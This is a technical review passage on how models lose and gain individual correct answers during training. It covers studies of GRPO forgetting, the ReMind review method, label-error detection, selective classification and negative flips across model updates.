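At every stage of training, models lost some questions they had answered correctly and gained others they had answered wrongly. After further pretraining on code or mathematics, they usually lost more general questions than they gained. After reasoning training with little data, most models gained more than they lost. With a lot of data, the results varied too much for the researchers to explain with a single factor. Larger models tended to lose less. When models learned to follow instructions, for example, the lost share was 8.5% for a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion weights and 6.7% for one with 32 billion.

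INTELLECT-2 has the lowest result in the table, with losses of 1.3% and gains of 1.4%, and Harmon and colleagues suspect it had barely changed from its starting model. This makes it a useful check on the chance correction. Even with the correction, the measure probably shows a turnover of two or three percent when a model has changed little. Most of the losses in the table are well above that.

The balance of gains and losses often differed by subject, which an average over all subjects would hide. A distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 with 7 billion weights gained 34.3% of the mathematics questions and lost 2.2%. On questions about culture, it gained 5.6% and lost 19.3%. The culture category consists of only two tasks, one about sports and the other about recommending films.

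Averaging the weights from before and after a training stage did not reliably recover lost answers. It helped one model slightly and made two others worse.

### Identical totals from different questions

The chance correction applies only to multiple-choice questions, so for others a baseline has to come from testing a model more than once. Wang and Sang (2026) report several such comparisons in an appendix to *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring*, a study of how coding models call outside tools.

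In one reinforcement-learning run, a model with 1.5 billion weights tried to solve 542 programming problems at several checkpoints. At both step 15 and step 30, it passed 340 on the first try and 346 in the end. The accuracy curve is therefore flat between these checkpoints, although 85 of the first attempts had changed and six problems (1.1%) had switched between pass and fail, three in each direction.

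For comparison, Wang and Sang gave a different model the same 100 problems three times, changing only the seed for its random word choices. It solved 72 each time. The paper reports that any two attempts differed on between 15 and 24 problems, but the minimum was probably 16, because two attempts with the same score can differ only on an even number of problems. The weights were the same throughout, so none of these differences came from training.

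The two experiments used different models and problems, so 1.1% and 16% or more aren't directly comparable. But they show why a change in which problems a model solves isn't enough to establish that training changed what it can do. Greedy decoding reduces the noise but doesn't eliminate it. When Wang and Sang tested one checkpoint of a larger model twice with greedy decoding, it passed 428 problems the first time and 426 the second, so at least two outcomes changed. Software that processes requests in batches can calculate slightly different values depending on which requests share a batch, and that may be enough to change a token. This could explain some of the six switches between steps 15 and 30.

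Two models from separate training runs differed more. Both passed 248 of the 542 problems in a later test, but each passed 16 that the other failed, a turnover of 5.9%.

### Why reinforcement learning can neglect solved problems

*Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain* (2026), by Qin, Yang and colleagues, offers a reason why reinforcement learning in particular might lose solved problems. In GRPO, a common method, the model writes a group of answers to each problem, here eight. A program gives each right answer a reward of 1 and each wrong answer 0, and training compares each reward with the group's average. If six answers are right, the average is 0.75, which puts the right answers 0.25 above it and the wrong ones 0.75 below, so training makes the right ones more likely.

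If all eight answers are right, every reward equals the average and the problem contributes nothing to the update. Updates from other problems still change the weights and may make its solution less reliable. Training on the problem can counteract this only if it comes up again after the model has started making mistakes on it, and in a single-epoch run no problem comes up twice.

Qin and colleagues call a problem mastered when all the answers in its group are right, and they use "correct-set turnover" for the movement of problems into and out of the mastered set. If $M_t$ is the set of mastered problems at step $t$, the retention rate after $\Delta$ more steps is

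$$\frac{|M_t \cap M_{t+\Delta}|}{|M_t|}$$

The researchers trained Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that answers questions about images, and tracked its performance on a validation set. With ordinary GRPO, accuracy levelled off after about 100 steps, while the number of questions it had once solved but now got wrong kept rising. They interpreted this as losses increasingly offsetting new gains. That may be right, but the number was almost bound to rise. It equals the number of questions ever solved minus the number solved now, and the number ever solved can't fall. If accuracy is flat, each question the model solves for the first time, even by luck, adds one to the count.

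In a separate measurement, the model made at least one mistake in 269 of 1,275 reviews (21%) of problems it had previously mastered. Chance could account for this too. A model with a constant 97% chance of solving a problem gets all eight attempts right with a probability of $0.97^8$, or about 78%, so it would make at least one mistake in about 22% of reviews without having become any worse.

Qin and colleagues provide more convincing evidence from a controlled experiment. Starting from one checkpoint, they put the same mastered problems back into training either immediately or after a delay of 5, 10, 20 or 40 steps. They then measured how many problems the model still solved in all 16 attempts. Retention was lower after a delay than with immediate review, and the gap grew as the delay increased. Sampling noise is the same in both conditions, so it can't explain this growth. The gap could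 come from decline during the delay, the benefit of extra practice, or both.

### Reviewing what the model has solved

The researchers turned this into a training method called ReMind:

1. When the model gets all eight answers to a new problem right, the problem joins a queue with a probability of 25%.
2. Every fifth step, problems from the front of the queue replace 10% of the new ones in the batch, so review takes up about 2% of training.
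3. The model writes eight fresh answers to each of them. If all are right, the problem leaves the queue. If any is wrong, the problem goes to the back of the queue for another review, and the mixed results give training something to correct.

They compared ReMind with ordinary GRPO and with two simpler kinds of review that used the same share of training.

| Training | Average score on eight image-and-text benchmarks |
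|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 57.88 |
| GRPO | 60.25 |
| GRPO with review of random mastered problems | 62.40 |
| GRPO with review of random earlier problems | 62.92 |
| GRPO with ReMind | 64.06 |

ReMind scored 3.81 points higher than GRPO. Reviewing random earlier problems, mastered or not, achieved 70% of that gain, so most of the benefit seems to come from seeing old problems again. Restricting random review to mastered problems was slightly worse than choosing from all earlier problems, which doesn't fit well with the idea that mastered problems most need review. Only the extra 1.14 points from ReMind's queue support the researchers' explanation.

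The 1.14-point difference is large compared with the variation between ReMind runs. Three more runs with different seeds averaged 64.18, with a standard deviation of 0.03. That standard deviation is probably too low, because scores on individual benchmarks varied by up to 1.2 points. If they varied independently, the average should have a standard deviation of about 0.2, which is still small next to 1.14. But Qin and colleagues report repeated seeds only for ReMind, so the results don't show how much the GRPO or random-review runs would vary. ReMind also improved two stronger training methods, by 3.44 and 1.54 points.

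With ReMind, the model got about 155 validation questions wrong that it had previously solved, compared with 190 without ReMind. Both models had solved about 500 questions at some point, so 35 fewer of these errors means 35 more right answers, which the higher accuracy already reflects.

A finer test used 64 attempts at each question and focused on 292 questions that the starting model solved at least once, but no more than half the time. After ordinary GRPO, the model failed all 64 attempts on 32 of these questions, compared with 20 with ReMind. Failing 64 times is much stronger evidence of a loss than one wrong answer, but it could still be bad luck on questions that the starting model had solved only once or twice.

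ReMind also didn't prevent all forgetting. Of the problems that had passed a review by step 200, the model trained with ReMind later failed 11.5% at least once in 16 attempts, compared with 15.3% for the model trained without it. The comparison somewhat favours ReMind, because problems were included only if the ReMind model had just solved them eight times out of eight, while the other model didn't have to meet that requirement.

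### Has the model lost the knowledge or only the answer?

A model that answers a question wrong after fine-tuning may still have the knowledge to answer it. Harmon and colleagues are careful about this, and some of the largest losses they report look like formatting problems. Models trained heavily on code sometimes put their answer inside a Python program, or replied with a number from the options instead of the letter they were told to give. The losses after pretraining on code also looked much larger when the researchers asked the questions as a chat than when they first gave the model a few worked examples to show the format. The weights were the same in both tests, so much of the apparent loss must have come from the prompt format.

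Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, followed the answers and the knowledge separately. They used an artificial language in which every symbol expands into a pair of simpler symbols by one of several interchangeable rules, much as a writer can express one idea in different ways. After pretraining a small model on the full language, they fine-tuned it on text that used only half of the rules. They then measured two things:

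- how often the model still used the deleted rules in the text it wrote
- whether it still understood them, which they tested by swapping an expression in the context for an equivalent one built with a deleted rule, and comparing the model's internal values before and after the swap

Use of the deleted rules fell quickly from one half to almost nothing, but the internal values for equivalent expressions remained nearly identical. The model could also still use text built with deleted rules to predict what came next. This understanding deteriorated only after orders of magnitude more training.

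The two changes appear to have different causes. Early in fine-tuning, successive steps push the weights in the same direction, away from producing the deleted rules. With the researchers' optimiser, the weights move a distance of roughly $\eta t$ after $t$ of these steps, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Later steps mostly reflect which examples happened to be in the batch, so their directions vary and, as in a random walk, the weights move only about $\eta\sqrt{t}$. The number of steps needed to move a given distance is therefore proportional to $1/\eta$ in the first case and $1/\eta^2$ in the second. Cutting the learning rate to a third should make the change in behaviour take 3 times as long and the loss of understanding 9 times as long. Measurements at three learning rates followed this pattern closely.

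Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment with real text by pretraining a model on English and French and fine-tuning it on English alone. The model stopped writing French well before step 100, but its internal values began to show a loss of French only after step 100. It recovered French immediately when the researchers put French back into the training data before step 100, but relearned it much less readily when they did so later.

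Some of the lost mathematics answers could be recoverable in the same way. That would fit the records of Li and colleagues, in which many questions went from right to wrong and back within eight checkpoints, too quickly for the model to have lost an ability and rebuilt it. But the evidence is indirect. Luo and colleagues studied only supervised fine-tuning on a narrower version of the original data, and when they tried to change the formatting habits of Qwen2.5-Coder, a publicly available model, the separation was clear only in some cases. Solving an olympiad problem also takes more steps than choosing a language, so there are more chances for error. A direct test would train a model briefly on problems similar to the ones it had lost, then measure whether it recovers the lost ones faster than it learns equally hard questions it had never solved.

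## Does following individual predictions lead to better decisions?

A record of individual predictions can help people decide which training data to drop, which labels to check, when a classifier should decline to answer, and whether a new version of a model should replace the old one. (Knowledge Fusion, Temporal Sampling and ReMind also use such records, but to raise accuracy directly.) Most of these decisions can also be based on something simpler to obtain, usually the finished model's confidence, so the record is worth keeping only if it leads to better decisions.

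### What a record costs

Toneva and colleagues call checking every image after every weight update "prohibitively expensive". With 50,000 images in batches of 128, the whole training set would pass through the network 391 times per epoch. Their workaround adds almost no computation. Daga and Ramu make one extra pass after each epoch, which adds roughly a third to the computation, because computing the gradients takes about twice as much work as making the predictions.

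Storing the results is cheap. The predicted labels of 50,000 images over 200 epochs take up 10 megabytes at one byte each.

But that record has no history for new images. To get one, the developer has to keep the checkpoints and run the new image through each of them. A ResNet-18 has about 12 million weights, which take up 48 megabytes, so 200 checkpoints take up almost 10 gigabytes. Each new image also needs 200 predictions instead of one. A single checkpoint of a language model with 8 billion weights takes up 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight. Language models also have to write out their answers, so testing each of eight checkpoints on 500 problems, with 64 attempts per problem, means generating 256,000 solutions.

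### Removing training data

A network may learn little from images it never forgets, so later training runs could leave them out. Toneva and colleagues tested this by removing the CIFAR-10 training images with the lowest forgetting counts and training a new network on the rest. Test accuracy was about the same without 30% of the images, and less than 0.2 points lower without 35%. When they removed images at random instead, accuracy fell quickly. They could remove 50% of the scrambled digits and 80% of MNIST, which are simpler datasets.

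They also removed 5,000 images at a time from different parts of the ranking. Removing images with higher forgetting counts generally hurt accuracy more, but the effect was smaller for the most forgotten images, some of which may have had wrong labels.

Getting the counts requires first training a network on all the images, which reduces the saving in computation. Toneva and colleagues needed 2 hours to train a ResNet-18 and 8 hours to train a larger WideResNet. The smaller network's ranking also worked for the larger one. If training time is proportional to the number of images, the WideResNet needs 5.6 hours to train on the remaining 70%. Adding the 2 hours for the ranking gives 7.6 hours, a saving of 24 minutes. The method is worthwhile only if the developer reuses the ranking for many runs or stops the ranking run early.

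On larger data, another score outperformed forgetting counts. *Beyond neural scaling laws* (2022) compares eight difficulty scores on ImageNet, including the forgetting count, by training on the images each score ranks hardest. Most scores beat random removal, but only a few matched training on the full dataset when about 80% of the images remained. Selecting images by any of the scores made class sizes more unequal, which lowered accuracy until the researchers partly rebalanced the classes. The strongest existing score was memorization, which measures how much a network's chance of getting an image right depends on having trained on that image. Computing it takes too many training runs for everyday use.

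The researchers then matched memorization on ImageNet with a score that takes less computation and needs no labels or training history. They took a network that had already learned from unlabelled images, clustered the images by its internal values, and ranked each image by its distance from the nearest cluster centre. Images close to a centre tend to resemble many others, so they can be removed first. Removing images in this order worked as well as memorization or better until only 70% to 80% of the images remained.

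The paper's mathematical model predicts that keeping the hard examples helps when the original dataset is large but does worse than removing examples at random when the dataset is small, because the network then needs easy examples to learn the basics. A ResNet-18 trained on different amounts of CIFAR-10 showed much the same pattern. Toneva and colleagues started from the full 50,000 images, which may be why they didn't see this problem.

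Errors in the ranking limit how much data can be removed. In the mathematical model, the ranking comes from a quickly trained classifier whose weights point in a slightly wrong direction. If the direction is off by 10 degrees, keeping less than 24% of a very large dataset brings no further improvement, and at 20 degrees the limit is 46%. This matters for forgetting counts because Kwok and colleagues found that difficulty rankings from a few runs disagree by thousands of ranks on many individual images. *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) argues more generally that methods which score each example are unsuited to keeping 30% of the data or less. Fine-tuning can be an exception. In *Beyond neural scaling laws*, a network pretrained on a large image collection needed only 10% of CIFAR-10 to match the result of fine-tuning on all of it.

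These experiments date from 2018 to 2023 and used image classifiers, so they are a poor guide to choosing text for current language models. The newer method in *Theory-Guided Instance-Dependent Early Stopping* skips updates from examples whose loss has settled, so there is no need to decide in advance which examples to discard.

### Finding wrong labels

When Toneva and colleagues changed some of the CIFAR-10 labels, those images became the most forgotten, which suggests that forgetting counts could help find labelling errors. But the count could miss some errors. If a network predicts a different label at every epoch and memorises the false one only at the end, the image goes from wrong to right once and has no forgetting events. None of the mislabelled images in their experiment had zero forgetting events, but a measure that includes the size of each error avoids the problem.

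*Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking* (2020) proposes such a measure. At each epoch, the margin is the network's raw score for the assigned label minus its highest score for any other class. The area under the margin, or AUM, is the average over all $T$ epochs:

$$\text{AUM}(x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Bigl(z^{(t)}_{\text{label}} - \max_{c \neq \text{label}} z^{(t)}_{c}\Bigr)$$

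A positive margin means that the network agrees with the label. The made-up histories below show how the two measures differ.

| Image | Margin at each of five epochs | AUM | Forgetting events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary truck, labelled "truck" | 1, 3, 5, 6, 7 | 4.4 | 0 |
| Cat, wrongly labelled "dog" | −4, −5, −4, −1, 2 | −2.4 | 0 |
| Antique car, labelled "auto" | 1, −1, −3, −2, 1 | −0.8 | 1 |

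The ordinary truck and the mislabelled cat have the same forgetting count but very different AUMs. To decide how low an AUM must be for a label to be suspect, the researchers add to the training set fake examples that behave like mislabelled ones. They then treat any real example with a similar or lower AUM as mislabelled.

Dataset cartography, which Swabha Swayamdipta and colleagues introduced in 2020, sorts examples into easy, hard and ambiguous ones by the probability that the model gives to the assigned label during training. This probability is consistently high for easy examples, consistently low for hard ones, and varies a lot for ambiguous ones. *Training Gradient Boosted Decision Trees on Tabular Data Containing Label Noise* (2024) applies both methods to classifiers that add up the outputs of many small decision trees, using the prediction after each added tree instead of after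 each epoch.

Here a training history has an advantage over the finished model, because by the end of training a large network may have memorised the false labels and predict them with high confidence, though in the CIFAR-10 example of Yang and colleagues this happened only late. Developers may not need the full history, however. One early checkpoint might flag most of the same images, and so might a network that never trained on them. Kwok and colleagues found that average loss, average accuracy and forgetting counts mostly measure the same thing, so the choice of score may matter less than measuring before the network has memorised the labels.

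The harder problem is the antique car. Its AUM is negative although its label is correct, and a developer who deleted everything below zero would lose it. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Memorization in deep learning*, survey research on why this is costly: memorising rare examples helps a network with similar rare cases that it meets later. Even the memorization score can't tell the two kinds apart. It is defined as

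$$\text{mem}(x, y) = \Pr[\text{right, trained with } x] - \Pr[\text{right, trained without } x]$$

where "right" means that the network predicts the assigned label. Suppose networks give an antique car its label 95% of the time if they trained on it and 35% of the time if they didn't. For the cat labelled "dog", the figures might be 90% and 2%. The scores are 0.60 and 0.88, so the network has memorised both, but only the car helps it recognise other antique cars.

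*Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting* (2022) offers a way to separate mislabelled, rare and complex examples. It trains a network on one half of the data until every prediction is right, continues on the other half alone, and records how quickly the network forgets the first half, meaning that it starts to get those examples wrong. The paper proves that a simplified linear model eventually forgets both mislabelled and rare examples, but the mislabelled ones much faster. The model doesn't forget examples that are merely complex.

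The proof assumes that the second half contains no rare or mislabelled examples, which a random split wouldn't guarantee. Other antique cars in the second half might help the network retain what it learned from those in the first, making rare examples easier to tell from errors. Repeated labelling mistakes would have the opposite effect, since maples labelled "oak" in the second half would reinforce the same error in the first. The safest use of all these scores is to choose which labels a person should check first, because a false alarm then takes a few seconds of someone's time rather than removing a useful training example.

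### Declining to answer

A classifier that screens medical images could pass difficult cases to a doctor. Its developer has to balance coverage, the share of inputs it answers, against the error rate on those answers. In the usual method, softmax response, the classifier answers only if the highest probability from the finished network exceeds a threshold.

Rabanser, Thudi and colleagues (2022), in *Selective Classification Via Neural Network Training Dynamics*, use saved checkpoints instead. The classifier runs a new input through them and checks when their labels last differed from the final one. If the last disagreement came after a fraction $t$ of training, the simpler version of the method gives the input a score of

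$$s = 1 - t^k$$

where $k$ is a constant between 0 and 1. Suppose the final label for two pictures is "dog", and one checkpoint disagrees on each, at 20% of training for the first picture and at 80% for the second. With $k = 1$, the scores are 0.8 and 0.2, so a threshold of 0.5 accepts only the first. The more robust version averages over the disagreements instead of relying on a single checkpoint. Neither needs the correct label of the new input, because the method compares predictions only with one another.

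The table shows how many test images each method could answer while keeping the error rate at or very near a fixed target. SVHN is a dataset of photographed house numbers. The last column covers self-adaptive training, which uses a network's earlier predictions in the training loss but needs only the finished network after training.

| Dataset and target error rate | Checkpoint disagreement | Softmax response | Self-adaptive training |
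|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2% | 91.2% | 85.8% | 90.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.5% | 75.9% | 71.2% | 76.0% |
| SVHN, 2% | 98.5% | 97.6% | 98.2% |
| SVHN, 0.5% | 88.1% | 70.0% | 87.9% |
| Cats and dogs, 2% | 97.7% | 95.1% | 98.2% |
| Cats and dogs, 0.5% | 85.7% | 68.4% | 86.0% |

Checkpoint disagreement clearly beats the confidence of an ordinary finished network, especially when the developer tolerates few errors. On SVHN with a 0.5% error target, it lets the network classify 18 more of every 100 images. But self-adaptive training comes within one percentage point of checkpoint disagreement on every dataset and target that Rabanser and colleagues report, and it needs only one prediction per image. If the checkpoints were saved, checkpoint disagreement is more attractive for a model already in use because it doesn't require retraining.

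The gain also depends on the task. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), which presents a later form of the method, illustrates this with an artificial classification problem. Disagreement among checkpoints helps where the classes overlap, but as the problem gets easier, the method eventually makes the same choices as softmax response.

The approach can miss mistakes that stay the same across checkpoints. In InstanceFlow, the classifier eventually labeled the antique cars "truck" and mostly kept that label. If the switch came early enough in training, later checkpoints would agree with each other and the classifier would confidently give the wrong answer.

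### Replacing a model

Suppose a photo app gets a new classifier that makes fewer mistakes overall but mislabels pictures that the old one had sorted correctly. Users will notice those mistakes, and other software that relied on the old answers may stop working. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, define the negative flip rate as the share of all test examples that the old model gets right and the new one gets wrong:

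$$\text{NFR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\bigl[\hat{y}_i^{\text{old}} = y_i \text{ and } \hat{y}_i^{\text{new}} \neq y_i\bigr]$$

This is the lost share between two versions of a model, so measuring it requires comparing their individual predictions. That takes only two sets of predictions on one test set.

Yan and colleagues compared two ResNet-152 networks that differed only in their random starting weights. Both were 78.3% accurate on ImageNet, but they differed on 10.4% of the images. If gains and losses were equal, replacing one with the other would cause 5.2% negative flips without improving accuracy. Even replacing AlexNet, a much weaker network from 2012, with a ResNet-152 caused about 3% negative flips.

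To reduce negative flips, the paper trains the new network to reproduce the old network's raw scores as well as the correct labels. Its version of this method, focal distillation, gives matching the old scores six times as much weight on images the old network classified correctly as on other images. The paper also tests replacing one ensemble of 16 networks with another. It doesn't report the gained share in the last column, which is calculated from the error rates and the lost share.

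| Replacement on ImageNet | Old error | New error | Lost (negative flips) | Gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 by ResNet-18, ordinary training | 30.24% | 30.29% | 6.44% | 6.39% |
| The same, ordinary distillation | 30.24% | 31.12% | 3.90% | 3.02% |
| The same, focal distillation | 30.24% | 30.47% | 2.35% | 2.12% |
| Ensemble by ensemble | 26.07% | 25.98% | 1.70% | 1.79% |
| ResNet-18 by ResNet-50, ordinary training | 30.24% | 25.85% | 4.89% | 9.28% |
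| The same, focal distillation | 30.24% | 26.53% | 2.92% | 6.63% |

Focal distillation cut the negative flips between two equally good networks by almost two thirds. When the new network was better than the old one, the method prevented negative flips on 1.97% of the images but gave up improvements on 2.65%. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much worse a new mistake is than an old one left uncorrected.

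It is less certain that the extra weight on correctly classified images explains the gain over ordinary distillation. The old network probably classified most training images correctly, so multiplying their weight by six would have made distillation much stronger overall. Yan and colleagues don't report a run with equally strong distillation on all images, which would show whether the record of right and wrong answers mattered.

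### Predicting changes by retraining

Before an update, a developer might want to know which answers are likely to change, for example so that a person can check them. Yan and colleagues tried using an ensemble's uncertainty estimates for this. Negative flips tended to have high uncertainty, but so did many other images, so the estimates didn't clearly separate the two.

Another option is to retrain the current model with different seeds and mark every example on which the copies disagree. Watson-Daniels and colleagues did this with data on income, credit and mortgages. They simulated a small update by increasing the training data from 95% of the dataset to all of it. With ordinary networks, the copies disagreed on only 2% to 5% of the test examples, but these included 73% to 85% of the predictions that changed in the update. When the training data doubled, the examples on which the copies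 disagreed included only 47% to 68% of the changed predictions. The confidence of a single ordinary network was a useful guide to which predictions would change on some datasets, but less useful on others.

In *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning*, Prastalo and Jablonka (2026) trained small networks to predict properties of molecules and materials, such as whether a compound is toxic. They retrained each network ten times, each time on a new training set drawn at random from the same pool, with repeats allowed. Across nine datasets, two retrained networks differed in accuracy by 1.3 to 4.2 points on average but disagreed on 8.0% to 21.8% of the test items. On the most unbalanced datasets, predictions for the rarer class were two to four times as unstable as those for the common one.

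They then ranked the test items by how likely their predictions were to change. The top tenth contained 25% to 60% of all changes when they ranked by churn between retrained networks, and 21% to 47% when they ranked by entropy, which measures how evenly a single network spreads its probabilities over the classes. A random tenth would contain only 10%. Churn was better on every dataset, by 1 to 13 points, but entropy requires no retraining and its top tenth still contained 71% to 97% as many changes as churn's, which may be good enough for many developers.

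According to the study's detailed results, reviewing 30% of the predictions finds 48% to 83% of the changes with one extra training run. The introduction gives 58% to 100% for one extra run, but that range requires all ten. With ten runs, the ranking also comes from the same networks whose disagreements it is meant to predict, so the higher figures are closer to an upper limit than a forecast. The changes include improvements as well as negative flips. As Prastalo and Jablonka point out, a model that is wrong every time has no churn.

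The study also helps explain when ensembles make updates smoother. Yan and colleagues trained both of their ensembles on the same images, so the networks differed because of random choices in training, and averaging cancelled much of that variation. In the chemistry study, the training data changed too. Averaging five networks trained on one sample of the data made little consistent difference to churn, while averaging five networks each trained on its own sample cut churn by 40% to 54%.

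### Predicting changes from one run

If the checkpoints already exist, following one model's predictions across epochs takes less compute than retraining and comparing separate models. There is some evidence that prediction changes within a training run are related to changes between models. *Maintaining Stability and Plasticity for Predictive Churn Reduction* (Adam, Haibe-Kains and Goldenberg, 2023) reports that an earlier study by Megha Srivastava and colleagues found that examples whose predictions switch most during training also tend to become negative flips between versions.

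Adam and colleagues tested whether this connection is useful. They trained an old model on part of a dataset and a new one on a larger part, then chose between the two models' answers for each input. On CIFAR-10, using only the new model had a negative flip rate of 6.45%, where a negative flip is an input that the old model classified correctly and the new one gets wrong.

| When to use the new model's answer | Negative flips on CIFAR-10 |
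|---|---|
| Always | 6.45% |
| If its average confidence over all epochs is higher | 3.05% |
| If its final confidence is higher | 2.53% |
| If both are higher | 2.02% |
| A small trained network combines both models' final outputs | 0.63% |

On its own, the history was a worse guide than final confidence on 11 of the 13 datasets, including this one. Combining the two reduced negative flips and kept accuracy at least as high as with the new model alone. Part of this reduction is automatic, because a second condition makes the system keep the old answer more often, and a system that always kept it would have no negative flips. Adam and colleagues tried other second conditions alongside final confidence, and none worked as well as the history, which suggests that the history adds some information. A stricter test would compare the history with a larger required lead in final confidence, chosen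 so that the system kept the old answer equally often.

The method in the last row of the table uses no history. It had fewer negative flips than the combined rule on 7 of the 13 datasets, but on CIFAR-100 it lost too much accuracy to be usable.

Preventing the switches during training is harder. Adam and colleagues tried it on 1,000 house-number images by adjusting each training step so that, to a first approximation, it wouldn't raise the loss on any image. This prevented many, but not all, changes from right to wrong. The loss on an image can fall even as a wrong class becomes more probable than the right one, if the probabilities of both rise. The method also has to compare the gradients of all the images at every step, so it would be difficult to use on a large dataset.

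### Updates to language models

Few developers can afford to retrain a language model to see which answers change. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, looked for signs in finished models that an update would make individual answers worse. They studied five updates between successive versions of publicly available models with 7 to 9 billion weights, such as Qwen2.5 to Qwen3, and a sixth with a much larger jump in ability. The tests covered multiple-choice questions, mathematics and programming.

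Their negative flip rate is the share of the questions the old model got right that the new model gets wrong, whereas Yan and colleagues divide by all questions. If the old model gets 60% of the questions right and the new one gets a tenth of those wrong, the rate is 10% by the first definition and 6% by the second. Figures from the two papers therefore aren't directly comparable.

Sheng and Lu scored each signal by the chance that it ranks a random negative flip as riskier than a random question that didn't flip, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. On the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU-Pro, the new model's confidence scored 0.82 to 0.85 among the questions the old model had got right. Comparing the old and new models' outputs rarely improved on this for multiple-choice questions or simple mathematics. It helped more often with harder mathematics and programming, where a model can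 write a fluent, confident solution that fails, but the best comparison varied from update to update.

In practice, a developer often doesn't know which of the old answers were right. When Sheng and Lu included all the questions, the score for confidence on MMLU-Pro fell to between 0.59 and 0.63. This is probably because low confidence also picks out questions that both models get wrong, where going back to the old model wouldn't help.

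Sheng and Lu also tested a system that sends the riskiest 10% of questions back to the old model. Of the three cases they describe in detail, only one had a clear net gain: 1.8 percentage points, or three problems, on a programming benchmark with 164 problems. They chose the signal for identifying risky questions after seeing the results, so a developer who had to choose one beforehand could expect a smaller gain.
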